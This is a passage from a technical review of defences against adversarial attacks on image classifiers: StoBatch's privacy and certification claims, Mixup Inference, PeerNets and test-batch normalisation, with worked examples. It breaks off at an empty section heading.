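StoBatch reached 82.7% accuracy under attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.2, even though fresh noise of scale 30 on every image would make a digit almost unrecognisable. This is probably because every image contains the same noise, which the network can learn to cancel. However, an attacker trying to recover training images can also cancel it.

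### Does the privacy cost stay fixed?

DP-SGD uses the private data at every step, so its privacy loss grows with the length of training. Adding noise to the objective function can avoid this growth. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) explains that the privacy loss then comes from building the noisy objective and does not depend on the number of passes through the data.

The idea works well for simple models. *Functional Mechanism* (2012) applies it to linear and logistic regression. In linear regression, a record with features x and target y has the loss (y − xᵀθ)², and the coefficient of θ_j is −2yx_j, which depends only on the record. After adding noise to the summed coefficients, the trainer can minimise the resulting function for any number of steps without reading the data again.

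StoBatch extends the idea to deep networks with an argument that rests on three claims: the noisy images are private, anything computed from private data is also private, and each record affects only one batch. The second claim is a standard property of differential privacy and would make the number of training steps irrelevant, but the first and third claims do not hold.

If a batch contains two one-pixel images with values 0.2 and 0.7, and the shared noise is 9.8, the noisy values are 10.0 and 10.5. Someone who knows that the first image was 0.2 can subtract to find the noise, then recover the second image exactly. The noisy values differ by 0.5 whatever the noise is. If the second image had been 0.3, they would have differed by 0.1, so an observer could tell the two datasets apart with certainty, which no finite ε allows.

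The proof does not account for this because it equates adding noise to the images with adding noise to their sum. Adding χ₁/m to each of m images adds χ₁ to their sum, and suitable noise can make one such sum private. Privacy of the sum is not enough, however, because training uses the individual images, including products of their pixel values. The proof also calculates the sensitivity of the images by dividing a change in the batch sum by itself, which always gives 1. DP requires the largest possible change, which is 2d, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image.

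Drawing separate noise for every image would fix the logic, but the guarantee would still be too weak. With the noise scale of about 10 from the earlier example, releasing one noisy image would give ε = 1,568/10.04 ≈ 156, whereas the formula mε₁/Δ gives 0.1. An ε of 156 lets output probabilities differ by a factor of e^156, which provides no meaningful protection. Reducing ε for the images to 1 would require a noise scale of 1,568.

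Keeping the batches disjoint does not solve the problem either. Under parallel composition, if a trainer adds independent noise to each batch, replacing one record affects only one batch's output, so only that batch's privacy loss counts. StoBatch's proof relies on this rule when it multiplies the batches' output probabilities together, which is valid only if their noise is independent. But the batches share one noise draw, χ₁, so subtracting one noisy batch sum from another removes the noise and leaves the exact difference between the original sums.

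The labels cause a separate problem. In linear regression the coefficients stay the same during training, but in StoBatch they contain hidden activations, which change whenever the weights do. The trainer therefore has to combine the true labels with new activations at every step, and it reuses χ₃ each time. Suppose a record's label indicator y is 0 or 1, and the activation multiplying it is 0.4 at one step and 0.9 at a later one. With the same noise n, the results are 0.4y + n and 0.9y + n, and their difference, 0.5y, reveals the label. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) proves a privacy bound for a related method but stresses that the proof depends on a generalised linear model, in which the parameters affect the loss only through a weighted sum of the features. A deep network does not satisfy this assumption.

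The sensitivities in the table are also too small. The MNIST value of 4,950 covers a single feature map, but the first layer has 32 maps computed from the same image, and their privacy losses add up. On Tiny ImageNet, Phan and colleagues started with 15,000 training images (30 classes of 500) and enlarged the set to 45,000 by flipping images and changing their brightness, so each original appears about three times. If the three versions share a batch, replacing the original changes three records at once. If they fall into different batches, the batches are no longer disjoint in the sense the proof needs.

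None of this measures how much a trained StoBatch model leaks. An outsider normally sees only the final parameters, which may reveal far less than the noisy images would. But the stated privacy budgets, such as ε = 0.2, have no valid proof.

### Combining noise in two layers

The robustness certificate treats the trained parameters as fixed and relies on fresh noise added to the input and the first hidden layer at prediction time, so it does not depend on the privacy proof.

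Let b = Δ/(mε₁) be the scale of the input noise, so that 2b is the scale of the hidden noise. Suppose that an attack of size 1 can change the input by a total of at most Δ_x, summed over all pixels, and the hidden layer by at most Δ_h. Laplace noise then gives the DP limits

ε_x = Δ_x/b and ε_h = Δ_h/(2b)

Theorem 5 of Phan and colleagues covers any number of such noise sources. Each source s produces its own version of the class scores, in which only that source is random, and the final score of a class is the product of these versions. If the draws are independent, the DP limits add up. PixelDP's condition then applies with the sum Σε_s in place of ε_DP and with δ_DP = 0, so class k is certified against attacks of size 1 when

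L_k > e^{2Σε_s} max_{i≠k} U_i

where L_k is a lower confidence bound on the expected score of class k and U_i is an upper one for class i. The theorem is correct.

Corollary 1 turns the condition into a radius. An attack of size R uses up R(ε_x + ε_h), so the largest certified size is

R = ε_r/(ε_x + ε_h), with ε_r = ½ ln(L_k / max_{i≠k} U_i)

Phan and colleagues write the same radius as κφ/(κ + φ), where κ = ε_r/ε_x and φ = ε_r/ε_h.

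They present the combination as an advantage over noise in a single layer, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose that ε_x = 0.2 and ε_h = 0.3. With only the input noise random, the top class scores 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2. With only the hidden noise random, the same two classes score 0.6 and 0.3. Ignoring sampling error, the certified radii are

- ln(4)/(2 × 0.2) ≈ 3.47 for the input noise alone
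- ln(2)/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.16 for the hidden noise alone
- ln(8)/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.08 for the product, whose scores are 0.48 and 0.06.

When both versions have the same runner-up, the combined radius is an average of the separate radii, weighted by ε_x and ε_h, so it cannot exceed the larger one. It can exceed the larger one when the versions have different runners-up, because multiplying the scores then weakens both runners-up.

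Each certificate covers one image, because the finished model has the per-input form F(x; ω). The batch size m still matters because it sets the noise scale b, so for the same class scores a larger m gives a smaller radius. The batch size also affects the trained parameters. The certificate does not cover changes to the training data.

### Why the published radii are too large

Training uses a single noise draw, which shifts every image by χ₁/m. If the fresh noise added at prediction time is centred on zero, the images lack this shift and differ from those used in training. Phan and colleagues found that this notably reduces accuracy when the privacy budget is small. They therefore centre the fresh noise on the training draw and divide its scale by a number ψ, which they set to 2 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

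Changing the centre of the noise does no harm, since it shifts the original and the attacked image equally. The certificate depends on the noise at prediction time, so reducing the scale does matter, although Phan and colleagues state that the certificate is unaffected because the mechanism already achieves robustness during training. With noise of scale b/ψ, both DP limits are ψ times larger, so the radius is ψ times smaller. A radius of 0.5 calculated from b on CIFAR-10 should be 0.05.

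The MNIST radii are implausibly large even without this correction. The experiments averaged scores over 2,000 noise draws per image and used Hoeffding's inequality, which puts each average within 0.027 of its expected value at 95% confidence. Even if the network gave the top class a score of 1 on every draw, L_k could not exceed 0.973 and U_i could not fall below 0.027, so ε_r would be at most 1.8. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of μ can change the 784 pixels by 784μ in total. With a noise scale of 10, about three times the minimum in the table for ε = 1, the largest radius that Corollary 1 can give is therefore about 1.8 × 10/784 ≈ 0.023.

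Yet Phan and colleagues report certificates for MNIST at attack sizes up to 0.6, possibly because they again take d as the size of a patch when they calculate Δ_x. That would reduce d from 784 to 25, but an attacker can change every patch at once.

### Results under attack

The main baselines were DP-SGD, Adaptive Laplace Mechanism, PixelDP and SecureSGD. SecureSGD, an earlier method from the same group, combines PixelDP with DP-SGD and adds more noise to more vulnerable features. Phan and colleagues did not compare against Gaussian smoothing, on the grounds that it does not protect the training data, although PixelDP doesn't either.

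They used four white-box ℓ∞ attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and three multi-step attacks, including projected gradient descent. In their results, "conventional accuracy" means robust accuracy. Certified accuracy also requires the calculated radius to exceed the attack size.

| Dataset | Attack sizes | Budget ε | StoBatch, conventional | SecureSGD, conventional | StoBatch, certified | SecureSGD, certified |
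|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 2 | 89.59% | 78.64% | – | – |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 82.7% | 41.64% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05–0.5 | 2 | 45.25% | 29.08% | 42.59% | 19.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.05–0.5 | 5 | 29.78% | 8.99% | 28.31% | 8.72% |

The last two rows are averages over six attack sizes and attacks of 100 to 2,000 steps. Since pixels range from −1 to 1, an attack size of 0.2 is about 25 on the usual 0–255 scale, and 0.5 is about 64.

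On MNIST with ε = 1, PixelDP had the higher certified accuracy up to an attack size of 0.2, and StoBatch had the higher from 0.3. Between sizes 0.05 and 0.6, StoBatch fell from 84.29% to 72.41%, and PixelDP from 94.19% to 9.08% under the three multi-step attacks. But under FGSM, PixelDP still had 77.47% at size 0.6. A proper certified accuracy cannot differ between attacks, because a certificate covers every attack within the radius. These figures therefore describe attacked images that the method labels as robust, not the guaranteed lower bound that Cohen and colleagues report for Gaussian smoothing. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, StoBatch had the higher figure at every attack size, but the missing division by ψ = 10 affects its figures most on that dataset.

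Phan and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws (EOT). A long attack can do without this if it draws new noise at each step, but they do not say, in describing their experiments, whether their attacks did so. An attacker who knows the model could also fix the noise at its centre, which is the training draw, and attack the resulting deterministic network. With ψ = 10, this network should behave much like the noisy one.

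The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the attacks were too weak. With three-step attacks, StoBatch's accuracy fell by only 4.79 percentage points as the attack size rose tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. Accuracy stayed within a few points of 45% even with attacks of up to 2,000 steps. At size 0.5, an attacker can change every pixel by a quarter of its full range, eight times the common limit of 8/255. A classifier that is already wrong on more than half of the images is unlikely to withstand changes that large. More likely, the attacks missed adversarial examples because the gradients did not lead to them.

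In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the network had probably learned from many of the supposedly private images, without any noise, before the privacy loss was first counted. Tiny ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and haiphanNJIT's *StoBatch* code repository lists ResNet-18 weights pretrained on ImageNet among its requirements. The Tiny ImageNet training script is also named after this pretraining.

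### Simpler successors

In *When Adversarial Learning Meets Differential Privacy*, Phan and Thai (2022) list StoBatch alongside their group's later work on privacy for models that learn a sequence of tasks. Other researchers also aimed to combine privacy with certificates but used different methods. TransDenoiser (2022) adds private noise to a pretrained classifier and removes noise from the input before classification. Wu and colleagues argue that such extra components, including StoBatch's auto-encoder, are unnecessary.

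DP-CERT keeps the privacy noise separate from the prediction noise. For each record in a batch, the trainer makes several copies with added Gaussian noise and averages the gradients of the copies and the original. It then limits the norm of this average to C, sums the results over the batch and adds separate Gaussian noise in proportion to C. After training, ordinary randomised smoothing certifies the model's predictions. Smoothing needs no further access to the training data, so it causes no further privacy loss.

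The limit C holds for any network, regardless of how its activations change during training, which avoids the problem with StoBatch's coefficients. DP-CERT also draws a new random batch at every step. Its privacy loss grows with training, but standard methods can calculate the total, which is lower because a given record may be absent from a given batch. The prediction noise σ can be chosen freely, whereas in StoBatch the batch size and the privacy budget determine it.

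With ε = 3 and σ = 0.25, the version with Gaussian copies certified 41.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, compared with 3.3% for DP-SGD alone. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the figures were 94.7% and 50.0%. Replacing the Gaussian copies with adversarial ones raised the CIFAR-10 result to 44.3% at σ = 0.25 but lowered it from 35.5% to 31.9% at σ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend plain Gaussian noise, which also takes much less computation.

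On CIFAR-10, every version of DP-CERT had a higher certified accuracy than StoBatch, SecureSGD and TransDenoiser. Wu and colleagues did not rerun these three methods, citing their complexity and the lack of PyTorch code, and took the figures from the TransDenoiser paper. Among the three, TransDenoiser ranked first, SecureSGD second and StoBatch third, whereas Phan and colleagues had reported StoBatch ahead of SecureSGD. The later test used ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ radii and a different privacy budget, so the two rankings need not conflict. DP-CERT's lead may be partly due to its base model, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

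## Can randomly drawn companion images protect a prediction?

Randomly drawn companion images have not yet been shown to protect a prediction against an attacker who knows the defence. Mixup Inference classifies blends of the input and other images, and an attack designed for this defence removed almost all of its apparent benefit. PeerNets replace parts of a network's internal representation with parts from similar images, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on them. Neither method has a proof of robustness. Adding Gaussian noise to the blended images allows a certificate, but ordinary randomised smoothing already provides the same one.

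### How Mixup Inference works

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 60% dog and 40% cat has the label "0.6 dog, 0.4 cat", so the model should learn scores that change linearly between any two images. Pang and colleagues use this linearity at prediction time by averaging the class scores over blends λx + (1 − λ)s of the input x with 30 random companion images s. They set λ to 0.5 for models trained with mixup alone and to 0.6 for models trained with interpolated adversarial training, which blends both clean and adversarial images.

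The method has two versions, and both start by classifying the unblended input. MI-PL ("predicted label") draws companions from the class the model predicted. MI-OL ("other labels") draws them from the remaining classes, each with equal probability.

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.6, and an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the model predicts "cat". Suppose also that the model is perfectly linear and the perturbation has no effect on blended images. MI-PL blends the picture with pictures of cats, which gives average scores of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. MI-OL blends it with pictures from the nine classes other than cat, one of which is dog, so the average scores are 0.6 + 0.4/9 ≈ 0.64 for dog and 0 for cat.

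MI-OL has the wider margin here, but it lowers the true class's score on clean images from 1 to 0.6, whereas MI-PL ideally leaves it at 1. A large drop under MI-PL therefore suggests an attack. A third version, MI-Combined, checks for this drop and uses MI-OL only on inputs that show it.

### Does shrinking the perturbation help?

Pang and colleagues attribute the protection to two effects. In "perturbation shrinkage", blending multiplies the perturbation by λ. In "input transfer", the perturbation acts on a random blend instead of the image the attacker designed it for.

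Shrinking the perturbation achieves little by itself, because blending shrinks the image's own contribution by the same factor. Suppose an attack gives the wrong class, cat, a score of 0.9 and the true class, dog, 0.1, and its effect on blends falls in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.6, MI-OL gives cat 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and dog 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4/9 ≈ 0.10, so the prediction is still wrong. Under this assumption, MI-OL corrects the prediction only if cat's original lead over dog was below 0.4/(9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.074.

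The defence therefore works only if blending reduces the perturbation's effect by more than a proportional share. This is plausible for a perturbation tuned to the unblended image, and Pang and colleagues observed it for a ten-step attack on 100 test images. But an attacker who knows about the blending can tune the perturbation to blended images instead.

### Results against attackers who ignore the defence

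Most of the original experiments used oblivious attacks, which target the classifier as if it had no defence. Pang and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compared MI-OL with several per-input operations, choosing settings that gave them all similar accuracy on clean images. The table gives accuracy before and after an untargeted 200-step attack.

| Operation at prediction time | Mixup training, clean | Mixup training, attacked | Interpolated adversarial training, clean | Interpolated adversarial training, attacked |
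|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 3.1% | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 8.8% | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 82.0% | 18.2% | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Random cropping, better of two methods | 83.3% | 28.3% | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| MI-OL | 83.9% | 18.3% | 84.2% | 63.3% |
| MI-Combined | 82.9% | 30.7% | – | – |

With mixup training alone, random cropping beat MI-OL by ten percentage points, and only MI-Combined did better than cropping. With interpolated adversarial training, MI-OL had the highest accuracy under attack, but its three-point lead over cropping is small for a test on 1,000 images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MI-OL scored 42.5% and the best cropping method scored 41.3%.

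The benefit seems to depend on mixup training. MI-OL reached only 6.1% on a model with ordinary training and 55.1% on one with standard adversarial training, about eight points lower than with interpolated adversarial training.

These figures measure how well perturbations made for the undefended classifier transfer to each defended one, so they do not establish which defence would work best against an informed attacker, who could also adapt to noise, rotation or cropping.

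The oblivious perturbations may also have been weak. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that training on softened labels can hide useful gradients from an attack, and they count mixup among the methods that smooth a model's outputs. Their attack is guided partly by a second network with more informative gradients. One CIFAR-10 network trained on heavily softened labels kept 72.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. The guided attack also substantially lowered the accuracy of Mixup Inference, even though it did not account for the blending.

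### An attack through the mixing step

Pang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that reduced the accuracy of MI-OL with interpolated adversarial training to roughly 57%, still far above the undefended model's 42.5%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* identifies a flaw in that attack. The original paper's appendix describes averaging gradients over several blends at each step, but the code ran separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations.

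Perturbations that each work poorly rarely average into a good one. If half of the attacks raise a pixel by 8 intensity levels and the other half lower it by 8, the average leaves that pixel unchanged. Averaging the gradients at each attack step avoids this problem.

The stronger attack in *On Adaptive Attacks* computes gradients through the whole defence, including the blending and the averaging of scores. It uses as many companions as the defence and draws new ones at every step. With 50 steps of size 1/255 and the same budget of 8/255, it reduced MI-OL's accuracy to 43.9%. It needed no extra averaging over random draws (EOT), probably because the defence already averages over many blends.

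Mixup Inference gains at most 1.4 percentage points over the undefended model under attack, and it loses 5.5 points on clean images. Even that small gain is uncertain. *On Adaptive Attacks* notes that more attack steps or repetitions would probably reduce the 43.9% further, but it did not run them because the blending made each step require a lot of computation.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence that the attack could be stronger. For each test image, the paper's test keeps a network's feature layers but trains a new final layer with two classes. One class contains slightly altered copies of the image, and the other contains copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. Every copy at the edge is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find one. To pass, an attack must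 succeed on 95% of images. Both the original attack on Mixup Inference and the stronger one failed, although the stronger one scored higher.

How far the accuracy might fall is unknown, but the number of random draws can greatly change the measured accuracy of another stochastic defence. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the draws per gradient from 5 to 20 lowered measured robust accuracy by about 19 percentage points at perturbation budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

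### How PeerNets use similar images

PeerNets use companions inside the network instead of blending them with the input. Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2019), in *PeerNets*, add "peer regularisation" layers to an ordinary image classifier. At such a layer, the network has a list of feature values for every position in the image. The layer compares each list with those at all positions in a set of other images, called peers, and finds the K = 10 most similar. These links form a nearest-neighbour graph. The layer then replaces the original list x_p with a weighted average of its neighbours:

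x̃_p = Σ_k α_k x_{q_k}

Here x_{q_k} is the k-th neighbour, and the weights α_k are positive and sum to 1. A small learned function computes each weight from x_p and the neighbour. The input determines which peer features the layer uses and in what proportions, but its own features do not pass through the layer.

Averaging over neighbours can filter out part of a perturbation. In a simplified case with one feature and three equally weighted neighbours, the peers might have values of 4.8, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.9. For an input of 5.0, the nearest three are 4.8, 5.1 and 5.3, so the layer returns about 5.07. If an attacker raises the input to 6.0, the nearest three become 5.1, 5.3 and 5.9, and the layer returns about 5.43. The input has changed by 1.0, but the output has changed by less than 0.4. The output stays within the range of the peers' values however large the perturbation is, though a different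 class's features may well lie within that range.

During training, PeerNets use the other images in the current batch as peers, and the layer randomly drops 20% of the distances and 50% of the weights. At prediction time, the defender draws a random set of training images as peers, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, and averages the results over several such sets. Once the peers are chosen, the layer finds the neighbours and computes the weights deterministically. Test inputs never serve as peers for one another, so at prediction time PeerNets, like Mixup Inference, fall between per-input and batch-level defences.

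Averaging over more random sets made little difference. On CIFAR-10, using ten sets of 50 peers instead of one raised clean accuracy from 88.18% to 89.30% and reduced the share of predictions changed by the universal attack described below from 28.80% to 28.31%. Most of the measured benefit therefore probably comes from replacing the features, with the random draw mainly avoiding a search through the whole training set.

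### Were the attacks on PeerNets strong enough?

Svoboda and colleagues mainly report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes under attack. The table compares ResNet-32, an ordinary 32-layer network, with a version that has peer layers, both on CIFAR-10. The single-step results come from the preprint, *PeerNets* (Svoboda, Masci and colleagues, 2018). The universal attack uses one perturbation for all images, with an ℓ2 norm of at most a tenth of the average image norm.

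| Attack | Budget | Fooling rate, ResNet-32 | Fooling rate, with peer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient (FGSM) | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 71.1% | 17.7% |
| Single-step gradient (FGSM) | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.6% |
| Iterative, white-box | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | 45% |
| Iterative, using outputs only | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | 28% |
| Universal | ℓ2, 10% of average norm | 77.3% | 28.3% |

The two iterative tests used only 100 images. The peer layers lowered clean accuracy from 92.73% to 89.30%. In an unoptimised implementation, they also raised prediction time for 100 images from 0.4 to 1.5 seconds.

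Svoboda and colleagues also compared PeerNets with adversarial training, using the standard attack from a public CIFAR-10 challenge, whose usual budget is 8/255. PeerNets kept 64.76% accuracy, compared with 45.47% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. The PeerNets result is hard to reconcile with the table, where a white-box attack at the same budget changed 45% of predictions, leaving only 55% unchanged. Part of the gap could be chance, given the 100 images, but the challenge attack may have been weaker against this network.

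The PGD results also suggest that the attacks were weak. PGD fooled both networks on every test image once its budget reached 0.013 for ResNet-32 and 0.651 for the version with peer layers. These budgets appear to be fractions of the pixel range. If so, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves no classifier able to tell the classes apart. PGD needed more than this to fool the network with peer layers on some images, so it probably missed adversarial examples that existed at smaller budgets.

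One likely reason is that the gradient captures how the weights α_k respond to a small change in the input, but not what would happen if a different peer feature became a neighbour. An adaptive attack could instead average over random sets of peers and push the image's features towards those of an image from another class, which would also change its neighbours.

Svoboda and colleagues checked for misleading gradients and found none of the usual symptoms. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat those that used only the model's outputs, and attacks with unlimited perturbations always succeeded. But passing these checks is weak evidence of robustness. Naseer and colleagues studied two other defences that generally pass them, and their guided attack cut one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.0% to 1.1%.

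No independent adaptive evaluation of PeerNets appears to exist. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues, 2021), a later review chapter, repeats the original results and adds no new attacks. It notes that the defender must choose arbitrarily which training images to keep as peers. The robustness of PeerNets is therefore unknown, whereas attackers have shown that Mixup Inference adds little.

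### Why mixing alone gives no smoothing certificate

A smoothing certificate works because the noise distributions around the original and the attacked image overlap. Mixing with companion images from a finite pool does not guarantee any overlap.

With λ = 0.6, blending a single-pixel image of value 0.5 with companions of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.38 and 0.62. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.53, the blends become 0.398 and 0.638. The two sets share no values, so a classifier could be right on both original blends and wrong on both attacked ones. Correct predictions on every blend of the original image therefore prove nothing, on their own, about the attacked image.

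A larger pool hardly changes this. A blend of the original image with companion s_j equals a blend of the attacked image with s_k only if

δ = ((1 − λ)/λ)(s_j − s_k)

With λ = 0.6, the perturbation must be exactly two thirds of the difference between two images in the pool. If the perturbation is within 8/255, those two images can differ by at most 12/255 in any pixel value, so they must be near-duplicates. An attacker can easily choose a perturbation that matches no such pair.

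Drawing companions from a continuous distribution could create overlap, but a proof would require calculating how much, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of natural images. Another option is to use a base network with its own certificate, such as one that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The guarantee then comes from the network and would hold without the random companions.

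### A certificate for mixing plus noise

Adding Gaussian noise after mixing restores the overlap. No published certificate for this combination appears to exist, but one can be derived here from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The defender draws s from a fixed distribution that does not depend on x, adds noise ν with standard deviation σ, and gives the classifier f the input

z = λx + (1 − λ)s + ν

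Let u = x + ν/λ. This is the original image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ/λ, and z = λu + (1 − λ)s. Now define a new classifier h that receives u, draws a companion s and returns f(λu + (1 − λ)s). By construction, h(u) = f(z). The smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so it applies to h with noise σ/λ. If f returns class A on z with probability at least p_A > 1/2, the certified ℓ2 radius is

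R = (σ/λ)Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.3, λ = 0.6 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16, compared with 0.70 for smoothing without mixing at the same σ and p_A. The radius is larger because blending reduces the image to 60% of its original contrast, so noise of 0.3 obscures it as much as noise of 0.5 would obscure the original. Per-input smoothing with σ = 0.5 also gives 1.16.

Mixing can therefore improve the certificate only by raising p_A. In principle it should not do so on average, because a companion drawn independently of the input contains no information about the input's class. The best possible classifier for u is correct at least as often as the best one for z, which also contains the companion. Real networks are not the best possible, so mixing might still help a particular one, but only an experiment at equal σ/λ could show this. A defender could also use mixup only in training,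 as *SmoothMix* (2021) does to improve smoothed classifiers.

The certified radius also depends on how the defender combines the predictions. Mixup Inference averages class scores, which are low on blends even when the prediction is correct. With λ = 0.6, ten equally likely companion classes and a perfectly linear model, the true class averages 0.64 and every other class 0.04. Using these scores as p_A and p_B in the two-class form of the radius gives (0.5/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.64) − Φ⁻¹(0.04)) ≈ 0.53. If the defender instead counts how often each class has the top score, and the true class has it on 99% of the noisy blends, the radius is 1.16. Even this radius does not cover the budget used in the attacks, since a perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

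The original versions of Mixup Inference also break the assumption that companions do not depend on x, because they choose them according to the predicted label. For MI-OL with ten classes, changing that label from dog to cat replaces the one ninth of companions that were cats with dogs. This can lower the probability of class A by up to 1/9, in addition to the effect of the perturbation itself. The defender can allow for this by requiring a probability above 1/2 + 1/9 instead of 1/2, which gives

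R = (σ/λ)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(11/18))

In the example, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.02. With MI-PL, a changed label replaces every companion, and this argument then gives no certificate. The simplest remedy is to draw companions without looking at the predicted label. All these radii hold only if the defender controls the pool, since they do not cover malicious companions.

The ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies to PeerNets without a new derivation if the defender adds Gaussian noise to the input and draws the peers independently of it, because the whole network then counts as a random base classifier. The network may still use the noisy input to choose neighbours among the peers, since that choice is part of the classifier. Here too, the peers can enlarge the certified radius only by making the network more accurate on noisy images.

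## Does normalising with the test batch help or create a new weakness?

Normalising with the test batch makes networks far more accurate on noisy or corrupted images, but it also lets an attacker who controls a few images in a batch change the predictions on the rest. Researchers have also used test-batch normalisation to certify adversarially trained networks, although statistics from trusted images work equally well. Replacing the mean with a median stops most of the attacks tried so far, but it does not guarantee any prediction.

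### How one outlier changes a whole batch

A batch-normalisation layer rescales a network's activations so that the next layer receives values in a familiar range. It treats each channel, the set of activations that one filter produces, separately. An activation z becomes

z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(s² + c) + β

where μ and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, γ and β are learned, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an image network, the layer calculates μ and s over every position in every image of the batch.

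During training, the layer normalises with the current batch's mean and standard deviation and keeps running averages of them, μ_T and s_T. Ordinary prediction uses these stored values, so no input affects the prediction for another. Test-batch normalisation instead uses the current test batch's values, μ_t and s_t. The blend described earlier applies the weight ρ to the standard deviation too: s̄ = ρs_t + (1 − ρ)s_T.

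Suppose four inputs produce activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an attacker who controls the fourth input raises its activation to 40. With γ = 1, β = 0 and c = 0, the layer returns the following values.

| Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 40 | 13 | 15.65 | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.45 | 1.72 |

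The third input's normalised value has changed sign, although its activation is still 6. Many networks set negative values to zero after normalising, which would erase this input's signal. As the outlier grows, the normalised values of the three benign inputs all approach −1/√3 ≈ −0.58, so the next layer receives nearly the same value for each.

Blending reduces the outlier's effect but does not prevent it. With ρ = 0.5 and stored values of 5 and 2.24, the third input becomes −0.34. For any ρ above zero, a large enough outlier pushes the other inputs close to the same limit. In a real network, the range of pixel values restricts how large an outlier can be.

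### Better accuracy on noisy images

Stored statistics no longer match the activations when the test images differ from the training images. Gaussian noise, for example, changes the mean and spread of the activations in every layer. Normalising with statistics from the noisy test batch corrects for this if the noise mostly shifts and stretches the activations. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on ImageNet in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*. The table gives accuracy with stored statistics, then with test-batch statistics.

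| Network | No noise | Noise σ = 0.5 | Noise σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2% → 74.4% | 0.3% → 7.7% | 0.1% → 2.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 budget 3 | 59.8% → 58.3% | 0.9% → 47.3% | 0.3% → 39.8% |
| Training with noise of σ = 0.5 | 22.0% → 62.7% | 60.9% → 59.5% | 0.9% → 51.4% |

In the last row, a network trained with noise of 0.5 was almost useless at 0.75, but new normalisation statistics raised its accuracy to 51.4% without changing its weights. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples made during training, also recovered most of their accuracy. The ordinary network did not, so its features must have been damaged in ways that shifting and rescaling cannot repair.

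The benefit extends to other corruptions. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, snow, fog and similar effects to ImageNet images, normalising with test-batch statistics raised accuracy from 39.0% to 49.0% for the ordinary network and from 31.3% to 50.3% for the adversarially trained one.

### Certificates for adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks that use stored statistics are too inaccurate under heavy noise for randomised smoothing to work well. In their longer paper, Nandy and colleagues therefore replace the statistics before certifying. They add Gaussian noise to a varied set of clean images, pass the noisy images through the network once with ρ = 1, and freeze the resulting statistics. They then apply ordinary randomised smoothing to the network, with the same noise level and 100,000 noisy copies per test image.

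The table compares certified accuracy at σ = 0.5. The adversarially trained networks used an ℓ2 budget of 3. SmoothAdv is a per-input method that trains a smoothed classifier on adversarial examples.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with noisy training | 54.4% | 38.8% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training with new statistics | 43.0% | 36.4% | 30.8% |
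| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing with noisy training | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with stored statistics | 24.0% | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with new statistics | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 47.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the new statistics roughly doubled the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy, to well above that of ordinary smoothing. SmoothAdv did about as well, so much of the advantage over ordinary smoothing probably comes from adversarial training. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing was clearly better at radius 0.5. At radius 1.5, the adversarially trained network led by 11 of the 500 test images, which could be chance.

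### Do the certificate's assumptions hold?

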